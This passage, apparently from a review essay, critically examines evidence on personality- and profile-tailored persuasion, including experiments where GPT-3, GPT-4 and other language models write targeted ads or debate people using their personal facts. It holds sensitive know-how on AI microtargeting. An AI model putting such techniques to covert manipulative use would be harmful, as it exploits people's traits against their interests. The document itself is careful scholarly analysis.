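Political advertising provides a real example of both errors. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 experiments run during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week for 29 weeks, they randomly assigned 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, the campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction.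 Coppock and colleagues then considered what readers would have seen if journals had published only the significant results on this measure. There would have been one effect of more than half a point in the intended direction and three in the opposite direction, one of them nearly half a point. Theorists might well have attributed the pattern to the content of those four advertisements or the people who watched them.

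Measurement error makes this problem easier to overlook. When a small study finds a significant interaction, chance has probably enlarged the estimate, even if the questionnaire was noisy. But because noise shrinks effects on average, a researcher may argue that the true interaction must be even larger. *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023) illustrates this with simulated studies that each used a reliable and an unreliable measure. The unreliable measure produced fewer significant results overall, but in all 464 cases where it alone was significant, it also gave the larger estimate.

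### How to read a null result

Researchers often treat a nonsignificant interaction as evidence that a trait doesn't matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this as a common mistake, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

To interpret that range, a researcher has to decide how small an effect would still matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better", rather than the same, when their pain falls by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, so a treatment that reduces pain by less than that may not be worthwhile.

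A charity could use the cost of tailoring to work out the smallest interaction that matters to it. Suppose profiling donors pays for itself only if it raises the donation rate by two percentage points. If arguments A and B are equally good on average, an interaction of eight points means that A leads by four points among extraverts and trails by four among introverts. Switching the introverts from A to B gains four points for half of the population, or two points overall. Eight points is therefore the smallest interaction that would cover the cost of profiling, and if one argument is better on average, the interaction has to be larger.

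Now suppose that two experiments both estimate an interaction of one point, and neither result is significant.

| People | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | −11.4 to 13.4 | −9.4 to 11.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 point | −2.9 to 4.9 | −2.3 to 4.3 |

The smaller experiment is inconclusive because its data are compatible with an interaction of ten points. The larger one rules out any interaction big enough to be worth paying for. Lakens recommends making this judgement with an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the effect is below the upper limit (+8 here), and the other tests whether it is above the lower limit (−8). If both are significant at 0.05, the researcher can treat the interaction as too small to matter. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits, because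 each test allows a 5% error rate at one end of the interval.

Showing that an effect is negligible takes a large sample. If there were no interaction, the charity would need about 5,400 people for an 80% chance of ruling out an interaction of eight points or more in either direction.

By this standard, the nonsignificant coefficients for decision style in the Persuasion for Good data provide very little evidence. With 252 people, the 95% interval extends about 25 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so logical appeals might work much better or much worse on rational deciders.

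Researchers can also wrongly infer a trait effect when an appeal has a significant effect in one group but not in another. Suppose an emotional appeal has an effect of 0.25 standard deviations among extraverts and 0.15 among introverts, each with a standard error of 0.12. Only the effect among extraverts is significant, so a researcher might conclude that the appeal works on extraverts but not on introverts. But the difference between the two effects is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.17, which is no evidence of an interaction.

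### The search for the right lesson for each pupil

Educational psychologists faced these problems decades earlier. In his 1957 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Lee Cronbach urged researchers to look for interactions between people's aptitudes and the treatments they receive, including teaching methods. If they found such interactions, schools could give each pupil the method that suited them. Cronbach and Richard Snow spent years reviewing and reanalysing the resulting studies, and published their conclusions in 1977 in *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods*.

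Cronbach and Snow found many reported interactions, but few that replicated consistently. The most dependable involved general ability. Weaker pupils tended to gain more from highly structured teaching, while abler pupils did relatively well when they had to organise more of the work themselves. Interactions with personality were less consistent. Many of the studies were also far too small, and Cronbach and Snow recommended at least 100 pupils for each method. Even with two groups of 100, a study that splits pupils into high and low halves on a trait has 80% power only if the interaction is at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

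By 1975, Cronbach doubted that larger samples would be enough. An interaction between aptitude and teaching method might depend on the subject, the teacher or the pupil's age, and each of those effects might depend on something else. He compared looking for interactions to entering "a hall of mirrors". In persuasion, emotional appeals might suit extraverts when a charity helps children but not when it restores churches. If so, a persuader would have to test each cause separately.

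Interactions in education might be unusually hard to detect, but the conditions for detecting them were in some ways better than in persuasion research. Ability tests are much more reliable than a ten-item personality questionnaire, and a teaching method has weeks to take effect, whereas an advertisement has seconds.

### Do different people respond differently?

Reliable interactions may also be rare because people respond to messages more similarly than one would expect. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that new information shifts the views of people on both sides of politics in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to Coppock's profile at EGAP, a research network.

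In one experiment, described in a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby asked roughly 1,000 online workers for their views on a flat income tax. A random half had first read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for one. Among people who hadn't read it, Republicans and Democrats differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Reading it moved both parties half a point to a point towards Paul's position. The result was similar among policy professionals in Washington, whose views were further apart to begin with.

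In the 2016 advertising experiments, too, Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts on average, as did people inside and outside the closely contested states. The results hinted at an effect of matching advertisements to party. Advertisements favouring the Democrats improved Democrats' opinions by 0.11 points, while those favouring the Republicans changed them by −0.03. Republicans responded about equally to both (0.04 and 0.05). If the four estimates are independent, the interaction is 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.08, so even 34,000 participants were too few to establish whether it was real.

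Coppock and colleagues conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying to tailor advertisements. However, they acknowledge that they did not measure personality or need for cognition, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones. Their estimates also allow for more variation in effects than their conclusion suggests. When they broke the results down by party and state, the true effects on opinions of the candidates had an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 points, which is small on a five-point scale but three times the average effect. Part of that variation comes from some advertisements working better than others for everyone.

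Tailoring can also help when a message moves everyone in the same direction by similar amounts. Suppose one message moves Democrats by 5.5 points and Republicans by 4.5, and another does the reverse. Giving each party its better message produces 5.5 points instead of 5. Only the strictest version of Coppock's idea, that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone, would rule this out, and Coppock calls that version "trivially easy" to disprove.

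### Choosing a message for each group

In a 2022 experiment, published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether such differences are large enough to use. According to MIT News (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*), more than 23,000 people in the first phase saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The policies were an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, and universal basic income. The researchers then trained a model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on which people.

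In the second phase, more than 5,000 new people were randomly assigned to get the basic information, a random advertisement, the best overall advertisement from the first phase, or the one the model chose for them. Choosing advertisements by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than giving everyone the best overall advertisement.

This is a much better test of premise 4 than a comparison with mismatched messages, because it used the best generic message the researchers had as the comparison. It also meets premise 3, since the model selected the messages before anyone in the second phase responded. The method required a large enough pretest but no theory of why a message suited a group.

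Using up to four characteristics brought no further gain. Party may already capture most of the differences that matter in politics. There may also have been too little data, a problem that makes all interactions hard to estimate. Four characteristics with two values each create 16 groups, so each group contains on average only a sixteenth of the people who saw a given advertisement, which makes the model's estimate of what suits that group noisier.

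The 70% gain is also relative. If the best single advertisement moves support by three points, a 70% improvement raises that to about five, which is compatible with Coppock's view that differences between people are small in absolute terms. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a further experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

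Researchers still disagree about how far such results generalise. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that targeting depends on the disputed assumption that groups respond differently. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tailored messages from OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear advantage over its best untargeted message. MIT News mentions party, ideology, age and moral values as characteristics in the work by Tappin and colleagues. A campaign can look up many voters' party and age in public records, but it would have to measure or guess their extraversion.

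## Messages that language models write for a personality trait

A campaign that knew its readers' extraversion could ask a language model to write a message suited to each kind of reader. Two groups of researchers tested such messages in 2024. Later experiments covered other products, traits and countries, and one used language models to simulate the readers as well as write the messages.

### Prompts that name a trait

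Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The prompt for introverts described someone "reserved and quiet". These adjectives come from the TIPI, though the researchers made some of them more flattering, describing a disagreeable reader as "competitive" instead of "quarrelsome". The prompts included no other information about the reader.

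Participants rated their preference within each pair of advertisements on an 11-point scale running from one advertisement to the other, and the researchers tested whether trait scores predicted the average of two such ratings. In the table, an effect of 0.29 for extraversion means that participants who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion leaned, on average, 0.29 standard deviations further towards the advertisement written for extraverts. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

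| Study | People | Product | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | Phone | 0.36* | 0.29* | 0.40* | −0.17 |
| 1b | 471 | Phone | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.29* | 0.00 |
| 2 | 192 | Sneakers | 0.19* | 0.08 | 0.19* | 0.00 |
| 3a | 192 | Phone | 0.24* | – | 0.35* | – |
| 3c | 320 | Phone | – | – | 0.25* | – |

The last two studies used a different rating. In Study 3a, people rated one advertisement at a time, and in Study 3c, each person saw only one version, the extravert's or the introvert's.

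Tailoring messages to openness or extraversion had an effect in every test. Tailoring to conscientiousness had an effect for the phone but not for the sneakers, and tailoring to agreeableness had no effect in any test. Study 1a had a quarter as many people as study 1b, and all three significant effects were smaller in study 1b, as one would expect if chance had enlarged the first estimates.

Matz and colleagues then concentrated on the traits for which tailoring had worked. They analysed only openness and extraversion in Study 3a, used only extraversion for the phone in Study 3c, and left agreeableness out of their final study. This is a sensible way to follow up a result, and the repeated tests on new people make it unlikely that the extraversion effect was luck. However, Studies 3a and 3c retested the same few phone advertisements from the first study. Only the sneaker advertisements tested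 whether a model could write a second effective set, and they worked for two of the four traits.

Matz and colleagues count 33 effects across all seven studies. Thirty were in the expected direction and 20 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two significant results. The count includes messages matched to characteristics other than personality traits, which were no more reliable. Appeals for climate action matched to people's moral foundations worked for three of the five foundations, and exercise messages matched to a promotion or prevention focus had no significant effect.

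The researchers offer two explanations for why tailoring to agreeableness failed. Agreeable people may be open to persuasion of any kind, or the advertisements may not have mentioned what they care about, such as altruism and harmony. Both are plausible, but explaining the failure afterwards would not have helped a persuader who had already paid for the campaign.

### Openness and political advertisements

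For the first experiments in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky chose ten political advertisements from 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the United Kingdom. A language model had scored each text for how much it should appeal to people high in openness. Participants answered six questions about how persuasive each advertisement was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then 12 questions about their own openness.

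The researchers measured the match by the gap between person *i* and advertisement *j*:

Matching*ᵢⱼ* = |*z*(Openness*ᵢ*) − *z*(Openness*ⱼ*)|

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A person at +1 who reads an advertisement at −0.5 has a gap of 1.5, and a perfect match has a gap of zero. The matching score is this gap, so a high score means a poor match. The coefficient was −0.07 in a sample of 440 people and −0.08 in a second sample of 804. With the second coefficient, a gap of 1.5 would lower the rating by about 0.12 points on the five-point scale.

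Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they could matter in a close election. In their simulation, closing the typical gap would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people, counting someone as persuaded if their rating rose above 3, the middle of the scale. Nobody in the study reported a change of vote, so the figure is not an estimate of votes won.

The statistical model also has separate terms for the person's openness and the advertisement's, so the matching coefficient alone cannot establish whether the best advertisement differs between people. Suppose one advertisement has an openness score of −1 and another has a score of +1. For a reader at +1, the gap is 2 with the first and 0 with the second, so matching raises the second's predicted rating by 0.16 points relative to the first's. If readers in general rate the first advertisement 0.2 points higher, this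 reader will still prefer it slightly. The "nonpersonalized" advertisements in the paper's summary are those that matched a reader poorly. The study did not include a generic message that a campaign might have sent to everyone.

In two further experiments, the researchers asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite existing advertisements for people high or low in openness. The coefficient was −0.01 for GPT-3 (p = 0.057) and −0.03 for ChatGPT (p < 0.001). GPT-3 had barely followed the instruction, as its two kinds of text differed in their openness scores by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. Even ChatGPT's rewrites had less than half the effect of the real advertisements. Perhaps the real ones differed in subject as well as wording, and open people cared more about some of the subjects.

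The analysis probably overstates the precision of these estimates. Its reported degrees of freedom are close to 48,240, which is 804 people times ten advertisements times six questions. This suggests that the model treated every answer as a separate observation, although one person's six answers about one advertisement largely repeat the same opinion. If those answers correlate at 0.8, after allowing for how that person and that advertisement generally score, the standard errors should be about 2.2 times as large (√(1 + 5 × 0.8)). The results for the real advertisements would still be clearly significant, but the test statistic for ChatGPT would fall from 4.25 to 1.90, just short of significance.

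The same group, with Fabio Carrella, has since found the openness effect again in the three experiments on warnings reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which had 1,767 participants in total. The experiments used only advertisements from the original pool. They also used only people from the top or bottom 30% on openness, which makes an effect easier to detect than among ordinary readers. Still, the language model had scored the advertisements before anyone rated them, so the researchers predicted the direction of the effect each time. This is good support for premise 3 as it applies to openness and ratings.

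### New traits and a flawed comparison

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested openness again, along with neuroticism, which Matz and colleagues had left out. They showed each of 400 people one of four phone advertisements, written for either trait by a person or by GPT-3.5. People high in openness liked GPT-3.5's openness advertisement more than people low in openness did (4.14 against 3.71 on a five-point scale). They were also more inclined to buy the phone and to find out more about it. All three differences remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For neuroticism, the differences were in the opposite direction and were not significant.

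Meguellati and colleagues interpret the openness result as an effect of matching, but they compared different people's ratings of the same advertisement. People high in openness might rate any advertisement for a new phone higher, which would be only a main effect of openness. To rule this out, the researchers would have to check whether open people also rated the neuroticism advertisements higher. They have the data to do this, because they measured both traits in everyone and assigned equal numbers of people to each advertisement.

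### When the product has a personality

Xu and colleagues asked why matching generated messages to readers' personalities works in some experiments and not in others. They had GPT-4 write messages in Chinese about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Each of the 189 participants compared the high and low versions on a scale like the one Matz and colleagues used. Of the four combinations of topic and trait, matching worked only for vaccination and conscientiousness.

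Differences in the messages' arguments may explain this result. The smartwatch message for traditional readers advertised "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments". The message for open-minded readers called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what it does. Asking for a different personality had changed the argument as well as the style, and the open-minded readers got the weaker argument. According to the elaboration likelihood model, matching a message to its reader doesn't reliably make up for a weak argument, and may even make the weakness more noticeable.

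In a second experiment, with 219 new people, the prompt listed the features that every version had to mention. Matching effects then appeared in almost every comparison, with differences of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations between people in the upper and lower halves of a trait. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping the content constant, which they call semantic anchoring. They may be right, but they did not randomly assign people to the old and new messages. The new smartwatch prompt also included an instruction to avoid "overly flashy language", which could have helped by itself.

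A third experiment tested the method on five more topics with 210 people. Of 18 comparisons, 16 showed a significant matching effect, and the other two showed nonsignificant effects in the same direction. This gives some support to premise 3, since the researchers had chosen the traits and predicted the direction beforehand. Matching even worked for agreeableness, on at least one of three measures, when the message asked for donations to disaster relief. That fits Matz and colleagues' suggestion that their advertisements had failed to mention altruism.

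But some versions also appealed to readers in general. Xu and colleagues call this a topic stereotype, meaning that people associate music festivals with being outgoing and charity with being warm, and prefer messages that fit those associations whatever their own personality. The table gives the average preference for the more popular version, in standard deviations from the point of indifference. It covers the second and third experiments, in which the prompts fixed the content.

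| Topic | Version readers preferred | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Music festival | High extraversion | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Disaster donations | High agreeableness | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Flu vaccine | High conscientiousness | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| Flu vaccine | Low openness | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Photography workshop | High openness | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Collectible toys in sealed boxes | Low conscientiousness | 0.18 to 0.20 |
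| Smartwatch | Low openness | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| Bottled water | Neither | Under 0.20 |

These preferences can cancel the benefit of tailoring. The largest matching effect in the third experiment was a gap of 0.68 standard deviations between the two halves of a trait. If each half lies equally far from the average, introverts' preference for the extraverted festival message is at most 0.34 below average. It would still be about 0.3, so a promoter should send that message to introverts too. By the same calculation, one message would be better for both halves of the trait in the disaster donation comparison and in both vaccine comparisons. Even readers high in openness, as a group, would prefer the vaccine message written for traditional people.

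A personality test may therefore have little practical use even though matching was significant in 16 of 18 comparisons. A crossover is most plausible for a product like bottled water, which people don't associate with a particular personality. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that communicators start with the style that suits the topic and consider tailoring mainly when no style does. Their participants were young and almost all had degrees, and other audiences may have different associations. A persuader can find those out with a small pretest of the messages, without collecting anyone's trait scores.

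### Tailored messages against generic ones

The final study by Matz and colleagues came closest to testing premise 4. They invited back people whose personality they had measured six to nine months earlier, and 297 took part. A new questionnaire correlated with the old one at 0.88 on average, so the stored profiles were still accurate. For each person, the researchers picked the trait on which they were furthest from the middle of the sample. ChatGPT then wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. The researchers had first tried giving the model a whole profile, but it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent message.

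For each product, everyone also saw one of five generic advertisements, generated from the same kind of prompt without the trait. The table compares people who saw the tailored version first with those who saw the generic version first.

| Product | Gain in rated effectiveness (7-point scale) | Gain in willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend in Rome | 0.43 (p = 0.008) | $117 (p = 0.037) |
| Sneakers | 0.17 (p = 0.322) | $5 (p = 0.151) |

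When the researchers compared each person's responses to the two versions, the gains for Rome were about half as large (0.24 points and $58) but still significant, while the gains for the sneakers remained nonsignificant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a holiday offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the gain to personality. The researchers didn't look for the best generic advertisement, whereas Tappin and colleagues did in their political experiment. Also, no participant saw an advertisement written for a different personality. Naming any trait may give a model something specific to write about. The generic example that Matz and colleagues print lists Rome's attractions. The version for people low in conscientiousness tells readers to sleep in and forget about schedules, which might also appeal to an organised person who needs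 a holiday.

A more recent comparison with generic messages found no benefit from tailoring. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week. For each moment, versions of GPT-4o decided whether to send a message encouraging physical activity and, if so, wrote one. Half of the versions had the person's Big Five scores. Participants rated 2,345 messages on qualities such as relevance and effectiveness. Messages written with the personality scores did no better on any measure, whether the researchers used a simple prompt or more elaborate methods such as fine-tuning.

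Hofer and colleagues did find that people who happened to receive a larger share of personality-informed messages rated their messages as more personal, appropriate and professional overall. They suggest that rapport may build up over many messages even if no single message stands out. This finding is weak support for premise 4. The share was not randomised and ranged only from 40% to 57%, or roughly 10 to 15 messages out of an average of 26. The results were favourable on 14 of 17 measures, but these are not independent confirmations, because all the measures come from the same 90 people and the same small differences in exposure. Hofer and colleagues also chose the gradual-rapport explanation after seeing the results, and they call for studies that follow people over time.

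Better generic messages could also reduce the advantage of tailoring. In a second experiment with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5, to produce advertisements without information about the reader. People preferred these to human-made advertisements by 59% to 41%, especially when they appealed to authority or popularity. An advertiser using such a model should compare a tailored message with the best generic one the model produces, rather than the first.

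### Language models in place of readers

*Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation* (Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) included the mismatched messages that were missing from the Rome study, but its readers were language models. The study used 933 false claims that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact had investigated, each with a short verdict. The model Qwen3-32B rewrote every verdict for 32 personalities, one for each combination of high and low scores on the Big Five. Three models, including Qwen3-32B, then played characters with those personalities and rated the persuasiveness of the verdicts from 1 to 7.

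Matched verdicts scored highest on average, followed by mismatched verdicts and then the original ones. The size of the gaps is more informative than the order. The table gives *t*-statistics, each of which is a difference divided by its standard error.

| Model playing the reader | Matched against mismatched | Mismatched against original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 (8B) | 14.5 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 79.3 |
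| Qwen3-32B | 37.2 | 56.1 |

By this rough measure, messages written for the wrong personality beat the original verdicts by more than messages written for the right personality beat the mismatched ones. Most of the apparent benefit of personalisation may therefore come from rewriting a terse verdict at greater length. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to favour text written by AI, but argue that this can't affect their results because all the personalised messages came from a model. That argument holds for the comparison between matched and mismatched messages, but not for the comparison with the originals, which came from a fact-checker's website.

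Shared stereotypes are a simpler explanation than persuasion for the simulated readers' preference for matched messages. One model was told to write for an introverted, agreeable reader, and the other was told to play one. Both probably learned similar ideas about how such people talk. Their agreement shows that the message expresses the trait recognisably, but a human introvert may not like what the stereotype suggests. The simulated readers also disagreed with one another. Llama3 scored almost everything highly, and its agreeable characters sometimes preferred mismatched messages. Dell'Oglio and colleagues call validation with human participants the most important next step.

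*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) used language models to simulate people's survey answers about believing and sharing misinformation. Across three surveys, the correlations between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's actual answers ranged from 0.10 to 0.43. This gives reason for caution about simulated respondents, because tailoring depends on differences between people. A model may reproduce the average answer quite well and still be poor at predicting which people will believe a claim.

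Training the simulated reader on real people's reactions is a better approach. Kim, Han and colleagues (*PVP*, 2025) collected ratings of 28,454 images, each promoting a behaviour such as not smoking, from 2,521 Koreans who also filled in personality and values questionnaires. A small model trained on these data predicted the ratings better overall than OpenAI's general-purpose models, and information about the viewer's psychology improved the predictions. Such a model could screen messages before a human trial, but it learns to predict how strongly people say an image motivates them, not whether they change their behaviour. Kim and colleagues defend this measure as an established proxy and note that tracking behaviour for nearly 600 different messages would be practically and ethically difficult.

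### Preferring a message and being moved by it

Almost all the evidence for matching generated messages to personality consists of ratings like these. The scale with an advertisement at each end is especially limited, because it records which one a person prefers even if neither had any effect.

Matz and colleagues also asked people how much they would pay for the advertised phone. In study 3a, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert's advertisement, relative to their answers for the other advertisements. Study 3c was stricter because the researchers preregistered it and showed each participant only one version of the phone advertisement. Matching the advertisement to the participant's personality raised its rated effectiveness (β = 0.25, p = 0.026) but had no significant effect on willingness to pay (β = 0.04, p = 0.743).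 Extraverts were willing to pay more for the phone whichever version they saw. For messages about climate action, matching also had a significant effect on ratings but not on the amount people said they would donate to a politician.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect on willingness to pay for the phone runs from −0.19 to 0.27, so it includes an effect as large as the one on ratings. Matz and colleagues point out that behaviour generally responds less than ratings do, and that detecting a small effect may take a larger sample or repeated messages. Nobody in these experiments bought anything, so the amounts people named are only intentions.

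Researchers disagree about how well people's ratings of a message predict its effect, a dispute that Carrella and colleagues summarise in their paper on warnings. Critics object that a correlation across people doesn't establish a correlation across messages. For example, if a charity tests two appeals, people who already love the charity will rate both highly and give more after either, so ratings will predict donations even if the better-rated appeal raises no more money than the other. In reply, Carrella and colleagues cite a longitudinal randomised study in which anti-vaping advertisements that people rated as more persuasive also did more to reduce their susceptibility to vaping.

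That study is good evidence that ratings can help identify effective messages. Ratings are harder to rely on when judging matching, because matching may raise them for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The scale used in the openness experiments includes the statement "Overall, I like this ad", and an open-minded reader may well like imaginative wording without changing their opinion of the policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion by language models, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes for a similar reason.

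Experiments that measured attitudes directly have been less favourable to tailoring, though they matched messages to characteristics other than personality. In the GPT-4 experiment reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages tailored to demographic and political attributes, such as age and party, had no clear advantage. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that such simple attributes were bound to give a weak result and that the messages were barely personalised. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that the messages were barely personalised but call the objection to the attributes "puzzling", since these attributes strongly shape political views and campaigns can obtain them. They add that their study measured attitude change, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

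*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments in which most of the AI-written messages changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that customising them worked better than sending everyone the same message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals matched to the reader's demographic group raised more in donations than generic appeals in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong group raised less than generic ones in both studies, so a fundraiser who guesses the recipient's group may raise less than one who sends a generic appeal.

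For the Big Five, the evidence for premise 4 still comes mainly from the advertisement for Rome. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a message for their own trait, a message for someone else's, or the best generic message from a pretest, and then record a donation or a change of opinion. Language models can write the messages cheaply, so most of the cost would be recruiting enough people. If the matched message beat the best generic one by 0.1 standard deviations, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 1,600 people in each of those two groups.

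## Chatbots that are told who they are talking to

A persuasive chatbot can learn about the person it is talking to from a profile its operator provides before the conversation, or from what the person writes. Several experiments test the value of the profile by comparing a language model that has one with the same model without it, as required by Premise 4. Most of these experiments measure changes of opinion instead of ratings of the message. But the profiles mostly list facts such as age and political party, and sometimes the person's existing views on the issue, rather than personality scores.

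### Profiles in single messages

Researchers tested such profiles in one-way messages before testing them in conversations. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues while each participant was taking the survey. Some messages used one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, gender, education and party, while others used false facts or none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions, compared with a control group.

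| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On NATO, tailored messages moved opinions 4.7 points more than messages written for the wrong kind of reader, a highly significant difference. But the generic message was more persuasive than either, and it was also more persuasive than the tailored one on China.

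On average, tailored and generic messages did not differ significantly in their effect (p = 0.226). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from that p-value, runs from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better for tailored messages, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't significantly change the effect either (0.13 points per additional fact).

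Information about the reader can make a message worse if the persuader has to use it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that personalisation gives a persuader strictly more options. A persuader with a profile could always ignore it and send the generic message. But GPT-4 was told to tailor its messages, and on China this made them almost five points less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, or may attribute a group's most common opinion to all its members, which could make its messages stereotyped and off-putting.

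Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican, without naming the party, and showed the messages to 4,955 Americans. Compared with GPT-4's ordinary messages, messages written in the voice of the reader's own party were about one point more persuasive when they argued for a position and one point less persuasive when they argued against it. Neither difference was significant. The imitation may have been too subtle, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

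The profiles in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* were much fuller. Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the person's initial opinion, if they had one. To tailor its message, it received the person's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, city, state, party and ideology, and was told not to mention them openly. The tailored messages had no clear advantage over generic ones. The researchers designed the experiments to detect differences of about two points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

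Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise each text's main argument in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments in different words, so the experiments are a better test of tailored wording than of choosing a different argument for each person.

The experiments also included two kinds of six-turn conversation. In one, GPT-4 argued directly, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. The direct conversations worked about as well as a single generic message, and the interviews often worked less well. GPT-4 had the full profile in both kinds of conversation, so the experiments can't show what a profile adds to a conversation.

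### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues tested this by having 900 Americans debate propositions such as "students should wear school uniforms" against either GPT-4 or another participant. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a side. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

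In half of the conditions, the opponent saw six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The prompt told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to choose persuasive arguments. The table compares the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent with the odds in debates between two people without this information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
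|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without them | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal facts | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The paper's best-known figure is that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This restates the 81% increase in odds, since 1.81/(1 + 1.81) = 0.644. It combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it facts about the other person, so it doesn't measure the value of tailoring alone.

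Comparing the first two rows tests premise 4. GPT-4 with the facts had 1.81/1.22, or 1.49, times the odds of GPT-4 without them, and Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference. That implies a confidence interval for the increase in odds from about 1% to nearly 120%. The difference is therefore barely significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a negligible advantage to a very large one.

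The estimated 49% increase in the odds is probably too high, as statistically significant results from small studies usually are. Only 150 people debated each version, so an increase below about 46% would not have been significant.

Two features of the debates may have made a profile unusually useful. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its points carefully. And because people argued an assigned side, GPT-4 could learn little from their messages about what they really thought. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can write more and has better clues to the person's views. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4 with and without the profile, and suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised.

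Assigning sides also makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Part of GPT-4's success may therefore come from keeping people from persuading themselves of their assigned position, which matters less when they choose their own.

### A profile compared with other ways to persuade

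*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger project of three experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models about 707 political issues. The models argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The Oxford Internet Institute announced the paper's publication in *Science* in December 2025.

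The researchers tested three ways of personalising them.

- **In the prompt:** the model received the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it.
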